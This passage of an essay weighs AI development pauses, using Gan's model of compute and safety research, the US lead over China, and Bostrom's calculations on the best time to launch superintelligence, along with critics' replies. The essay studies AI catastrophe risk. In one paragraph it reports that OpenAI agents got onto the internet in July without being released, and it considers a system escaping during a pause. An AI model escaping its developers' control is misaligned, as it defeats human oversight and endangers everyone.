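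The AI Futures Project argues for the opposite timing, with most of the delay late in the process, when the risk of going too quickly is greatest and more capable AI can help with alignment. Gan's results allow for this, because if safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, the cap lowers the risk by 65 points, more than any other rule in the table. So the disagreement is about how much help people could get from very capable models that they don't yet know how to trust.

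### If construction stopped during the pause

Gan's two-stage policy depends on companies adding chips while they wait. He doesn't model a construction halt, and a halt might not stop compute from growing, but his equations give an idea of what would change if it did.

Suppose compute stands still during the 12 months of learning and then grows at its old rate. When development resumes, the developer has no extra chips, so capability research needs 50 per cent of its compute instead of 12.5 per cent. That leaves less for safety research, which would have to be 0.78 times as productive as assumed, up from 0.69. The loss to customers over five years rises much more, from 13 to about 57 per cent. This is because compute is, from then on, a quarter of what it would have been. In the model, the value of services rises with the square root of compute, so each month's services are worth half as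 much.

These figures somewhat overstate the difference, because Gan assumes that compute quadruples in a year, whereas Li recently estimated 2.6-fold growth in the world's supply.

Now suppose that the halt lasts throughout the period and that companies divide their compute in the usual way, with 5 per cent for safety. Research speed also rises with the square root of compute. At full speed compute grows eightfold in 18 months, which makes research speed grow by 5.78 per cent a month even before better models speed it up further. Without that growth, the same development would take

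(√8 − 1) ÷ 0.0578 ≈ 32 months.

Safety researchers would have 14 more months. If they were as productive as Gan assumes, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 63 per cent. If they learnt nothing, the probability would rise to about 91 per cent, because the developer would spend much longer with the most dangerous models. The halt would reduce the risk only if safety research were at least about 60 per cent as productive as Gan assumes.

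In this model, a halt that leaves companies free to use their chips as they like is therefore a much weaker safety measure than a one-year pause that moves those chips into safety research. Congress could combine the two by requiring companies to use a minimum share of their chips for safety research during a halt, but the moratorium bill contains no such requirement.

However, having more chips after a pause is an advantage only if someone can still make companies use most of them for safety. If the rules lapsed, or a new government dropped them, companies could use all the accumulated chips to race. A construction halt would leave them with fewer chips. Someone who doubts that any government could enforce Gan's second stage for 18 months therefore has a reason to prefer the halt, even though it does worse in Gan's model.

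### How much delay a rival allows

The 12-month limit on delay is based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of China's position. The organisation puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of Chinese companies' progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American methods. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He told readers that a six-week delay is "substantial" by that measure.

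The length of the lead determines how good safety research has to be. With the same limit on danger, the minimum productivity in Gan's scenario is 17.2 months divided by 18 months plus the lead:

| Lead over the rival | Minimum productivity, relative to the assumed level |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.72 |
| 12 months | 0.57 |
| 24 months | 0.41 |

These are the most optimistic figures, because they assume that developers could do nothing but safety research and still finish on time.

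The deadline applies at every level of ability, so a developer that fell 18 months behind would be overtaken even if it later caught up. The two-stage policy uses all 12 months at the start, so if the true lead were eight months, China would draw level two thirds of the way through the learning stage. The hardware freeze in the earlier calculation would delay the end of development by nearly 14 months, which is longer than the lead, and nothing would require companies to use that time for safety.

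Gan's model represents the rival only as a date, but a real rival would respond to a pause. China might slow down too, since its leaders also want to keep control of AI, or it might speed up if it saw a chance to win. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could start a pause alone and speed up again if China was about to overtake it. That limits the danger of falling behind, but it also means the pause could end abruptly, whenever China came close to overtaking.

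Governments can try to lengthen the lead. Amodei would keep export controls on chips, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills he supports for restraining China, including the Chip Security Act. Better security would also help. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments, so if they raced to superhuman AI, China might get it almost immediately afterwards. A company that moved more slowly and used the extra time to secure its models could end up further ahead.

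An agreement with China would gain more time than any of this. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States can gain at most a year or so by itself, whereas an international agreement could provide years and potentially decades. With a lead of four years, the minimum productivity would fall to about 0.26, which would leave a government room to overestimate the productivity of safety research by a factor of nearly four.

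## What waiting costs: Bostrom's calculation

Gan counts the AI services lost to delay, but not the people who might die waiting for better treatments. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, focuses on those deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from ageing and disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that a superintelligence with the right goals could find ways to prevent most of these deaths. People would therefore die during a pause who would otherwise have been saved.

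Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during surgery, but will die of the disease without it. Bostrom rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a roulette player who refuses to pull the trigger is safe.

The calculation takes a person-affecting view, so it counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom left future generations for later work.

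### From 40 years to 1,400

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live for another

1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years

on average, until an accident or something similar killed them.

Suppose that launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Compared with never launching it, a launch raises life expectancy if

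(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be

(1 − x) × 60 > 40,

and the limit would fall to 33 per cent. If life also became twice as good, the two limits would rise to 98.6 and 67 per cent.

In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. The lower limit matters more, because on this reasoning even 20 extra years would justify a risk well above 10 per cent.

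### When to launch

The choice between launching now and never launching is artificial, because safety research could make a later launch less dangerous. In Bostrom's next model, research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while one person in 40 dies each year until the launch.

Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of it a year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. A person also has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying that year, but would miss out on a very long life only if the launch was going to succeed, so the cost of waiting is about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, another year gains and costs about two points each, and it is time to launch. The general rule is to launch when the risk reaches

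p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the death rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r is the speed of safety progress. Removing a tenth of the risk each year makes r about 0.105, so

p* = (0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + 0.105) ≈ 0.19.

The next table gives the best delay for several starting risks.

| Share of risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
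|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A forum reader spotted the misprint, and the formula confirms the higher figure.)

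Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If research removes 90 per cent of the risk each year, a 50 per cent risk falls to 1 per cent in 20 months, and further waiting gains almost nothing. If research removes only 1 per cent a year, waiting a year lowers the same risk by half a percentage point but does harm equivalent to 1.25 points. Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and research is slow but still useful.

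### Discounting and the quality of life

The 97 per cent limit depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year of life now. If people discount each future year by 3 per cent, 40 expected years are worth about 18.2 and 1,400 are worth about 32.6. Launching now then beats never launching only if the risk is below

1 − 18.2 ÷ 32.6 ≈ 44%.

This table shows how Bostrom's refinements change the best delay when the starting risk is 50 per cent. Each column keeps the assumptions of the one before it.

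| Share of risk removed each year | Basic model | With a 3% discount rate | If life also becomes twice as good | If people are also risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

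Discounting makes a very long life less valuable, which gives people less reason to hurry. A better life after the launch gives them more.

The last column gives ten extra years more weight for someone with 30 years left than for someone with 1,390. Bostrom uses a coefficient of risk aversion of 0.26, based on studies of health decisions. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. But a person with a coefficient of 0.26 would accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death for a 60 per cent chance of twice as much life (after discounting). Most people would surely refuse that too, so the column probably understates how cautious they are.

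### How many people die during a delay

The model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Its death rate of one in 40 a year would mean 200 million annual deaths among the world's eight billion people, more than three times the actual 62 million. The rate is too high because the model gives a child and an 80-year-old the same chance of dying next year. This produces the right average lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the first few years.

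The actual death rate is about 0.8 per cent a year. Using that rate in Bostrom's formula, with research removing a tenth of the risk each year, lowers the risk at which it is best to launch from 19 to 6 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to almost 20. If it starts at 20 per cent, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years. The new delays are slightly too long, because today's population would age during the wait and die at a faster rate. Even so, the basic model's case for hurrying is much weaker than the table suggests.

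The best launch date also differs from person to person. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and the same rate of progress, someone with ten years left to live would want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left, nearly 13 years. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. A government that gave them priority would launch sooner.

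That assumes they would receive the treatments. One forum reader asked why everyone would live longer when the rich might keep the benefits for themselves. If only one person in ten lived for 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, average life expectancy would be 176 years. A launch would raise the average at any risk below 77 per cent, but nine people in ten would face that risk without gaining any years.

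### Fast development, then a short pause

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before releasing it. He expects safety research to go much faster once researchers can examine the finished system and use it to help them, then slow down after they have solved the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, developers need five years to build the system, and research removes 5 per cent of the risk in each of those years. After that, research removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for the next 12 months, before slowing to 5 per cent again. Those 16 months leave

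0.3^0.3 × 0.75 ≈ 0.52

of the risk, so they nearly halve it. Another five years would remove less than a quarter of what was left. If the risk is 50 per cent at the beginning, the best pause is therefore 16 months. At 5 per cent it is four months, and at 95 per cent it is five years.

If people could also choose how fast to build the system, and the starting risk were 50 per cent, they would do best to skip the five years of development but still pause for 16 months. This extreme case shows why Bostrom wants the delay to come late, when each month of research removes the most risk.

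The remaining danger is very high. After five years of development and the pause, the risk is

0.5 × 0.95⁵ × 0.52 ≈ 20%.

If developers skipped the five years, the risk would be 26 per cent. Gan's two-stage policy reduced the risk from 75 per cent to 8 per cent.

Bostrom also assumes that a finished system cannot cause the catastrophe until someone launches it. In Gan's scenario, by contrast, keeping the most advanced model in use for one more month carries a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe. The OpenAI agents that got onto the internet in July did so without anyone releasing them. Bostrom does test a case in which the death rate doubles during the pause, for instance because AI has helped people make new weapons. Some of the best pauses then become much shorter. But if the system itself might escape, a late pause is more dangerous than his main results suggest.

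### What this means for a construction halt

On Bostrom's reasoning, a construction halt now would be badly timed, because it would slow progress towards superintelligence without guaranteeing a pause at the end. He says taxes on data centres and laws against layoffs would probably slow AI whatever their purpose, so anyone judging them should ask whether a slowdown is desirable.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. He shares the worries about work moving abroad and a rush when the pause ends. He adds that a temporary pause could become permanent, which is a reasonable worry about the federal moratorium bill because it has no expiry date. But he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

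The deaths can be set against a reduction in risk. In the earlier example, a year without new hardware delayed AI by 5.6 months, or about 170 days. If superintelligence would have prevented every death from the day it arrived, that delay would cost

170 × 170,000 ≈ 29 million lives.

Reducing the probability of extinction by 0.36 percentage points would avoid the same number of expected deaths, 29 million, among people now alive. A halt that reduced the risk by a full percentage point would therefore be worthwhile even on a person-affecting view. That figure is an upper limit, since superintelligence might go wrong and new treatments would take time to reach everyone.

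### Counting future generations

*Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's 2003 paper on delayed technology, reached a very different conclusion. He summarises it as showing that, when future people are counted too, even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower existential risk. If humanity could flourish for 100 million years, waiting a thousand years would lose only 0.001 per cent of that time, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than about 0.001 percentage points.

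If humanity's survival matters most, the main drawback of waiting is that something else, such as a war or a pandemic, might destroy humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this danger against the danger of launching superintelligence. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch with a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would accept a higher risk.

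The background danger is much smaller than anyone's own chance of dying. If it were 0.1 per cent a year, an invented figure, and research removed a tenth of the AI risk each year, the best time to launch would be when that risk had fallen to

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.105) ≈ 0.9%.

This would take about 38 years, starting from 50 per cent. Bostrom's basic model gives 9.4 years for people who care only about those already alive.

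Even modest concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader reran the basic model assuming people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. With a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live for another 1,008 years, down from 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to 6 per cent. The best delay was at least four years for every starting risk and rate of progress in the rerun.

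### Häggström's criticism

Olle Häggström, the critic of Anthropic's 14-day wait, names Bostrom as one of the main influences on his thinking about AI but was appalled by the paper. Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that most people care about much more than their own well-being. Bostrom suggests that old people's concern for their grandchildren, which favours waiting, roughly cancels out young people's concern for their grandparents. Häggström replies that this covers only people who are already alive, and he also cares about future generations.

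He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is a guess, although a survey could test it. If he is right, a calculation based on life expectancy misrepresents what most people want.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before a launch. The comparison with surgery fails here because a patient can refuse an operation, and a failed operation kills only the patient. A failed launch would also kill people who had refused, and nobody would be left to have children.

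Bostrom answered similar complaints on the forum. He wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future ones. On consent, he said that an analysis can inform a choice regardless of who should make it.

Häggström calls the paper's statement about its limits a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown any reckless policy that follows from his calculations. That is a little harsh, since the first lines of the abstract state the limit and philosophers often examine one consideration at a time. But the paper's conclusion calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" without repeating that this holds only if future generations don't count, so a hurried politician could easily miss the condition.

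### Killing 97 per cent of people

A forum reader raised a different objection, based on one of Bostrom's footnotes, which allows p(doom) to mean the expected share of the population that dies. The simple model then treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies exactly like the certain death of 97 per cent of people. In the second case, the remaining 3 per cent would live for 1,400 years, and the average would be

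0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years,

two more than without superintelligence. The model therefore favours killing about 7.8 billion people to extend the lives of 240 million. The reader thought almost everyone would find this abhorrent, yet it is in one way better than the original gamble, because the survivors could have descendants.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and that it leaves out how the benefits are shared. He said he never meant it to show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. Some people also care about equality of outcomes, and the lottery would leave a few people with enormously long lives and everyone else dead.

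These replies explain why someone might reject the lottery without rejecting the gamble. The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is less convincing when a company knowingly launches a system that will probably kill everyone. The objection also applies to the more careful models. In the scenario with the 16-month pause, the remaining 20 per cent risk corresponds to killing 1.6 billion people for the benefit of the rest. Average life expectancy is a useful measure of the harm a delay would do, but it can't establish that anyone has the right to impose the risk.

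### Medicine without superintelligence

The opportunity cost of a pause also depends on how many of the treatments people could get without superintelligence. AI systems built for medicine might find some of them, and human researchers might find others. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing would justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, for instance, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. The total risk of death would be about the same as from waiting

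5 + 0.1 × 45 = 9.5 years

today.

A smaller improvement would also lengthen the best delay. Suppose that narrower AI raised the average remaining life from 40 to 80 years, while research removed a tenth of the risk from superintelligence each year. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay would rise from 9.4 to about 15 years if the starting risk were 50 per cent, and from eight months to more than six years if it were 20 per cent.

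Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and must then reach billions of people. But treatments that a superintelligence invented would face many of the same delays. A forum reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a breakthrough is without superintelligence, although he models the speed of safety research in great detail. Replying to another reader, Bostrom wrote that progress against ageing has been slow so far, but that AI might speed it up before superintelligence arrives, which he considers another reason to pause late.

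The number of deaths caused by waiting would therefore depend on what a government stopped. A ban on superintelligence alone would let companies keep developing narrower medical AI. A halt to data-centre construction could slow that work too, because medical AI needs the same scarce chips. Krueger's inference-only chips could run approved medical models but not train better ones.
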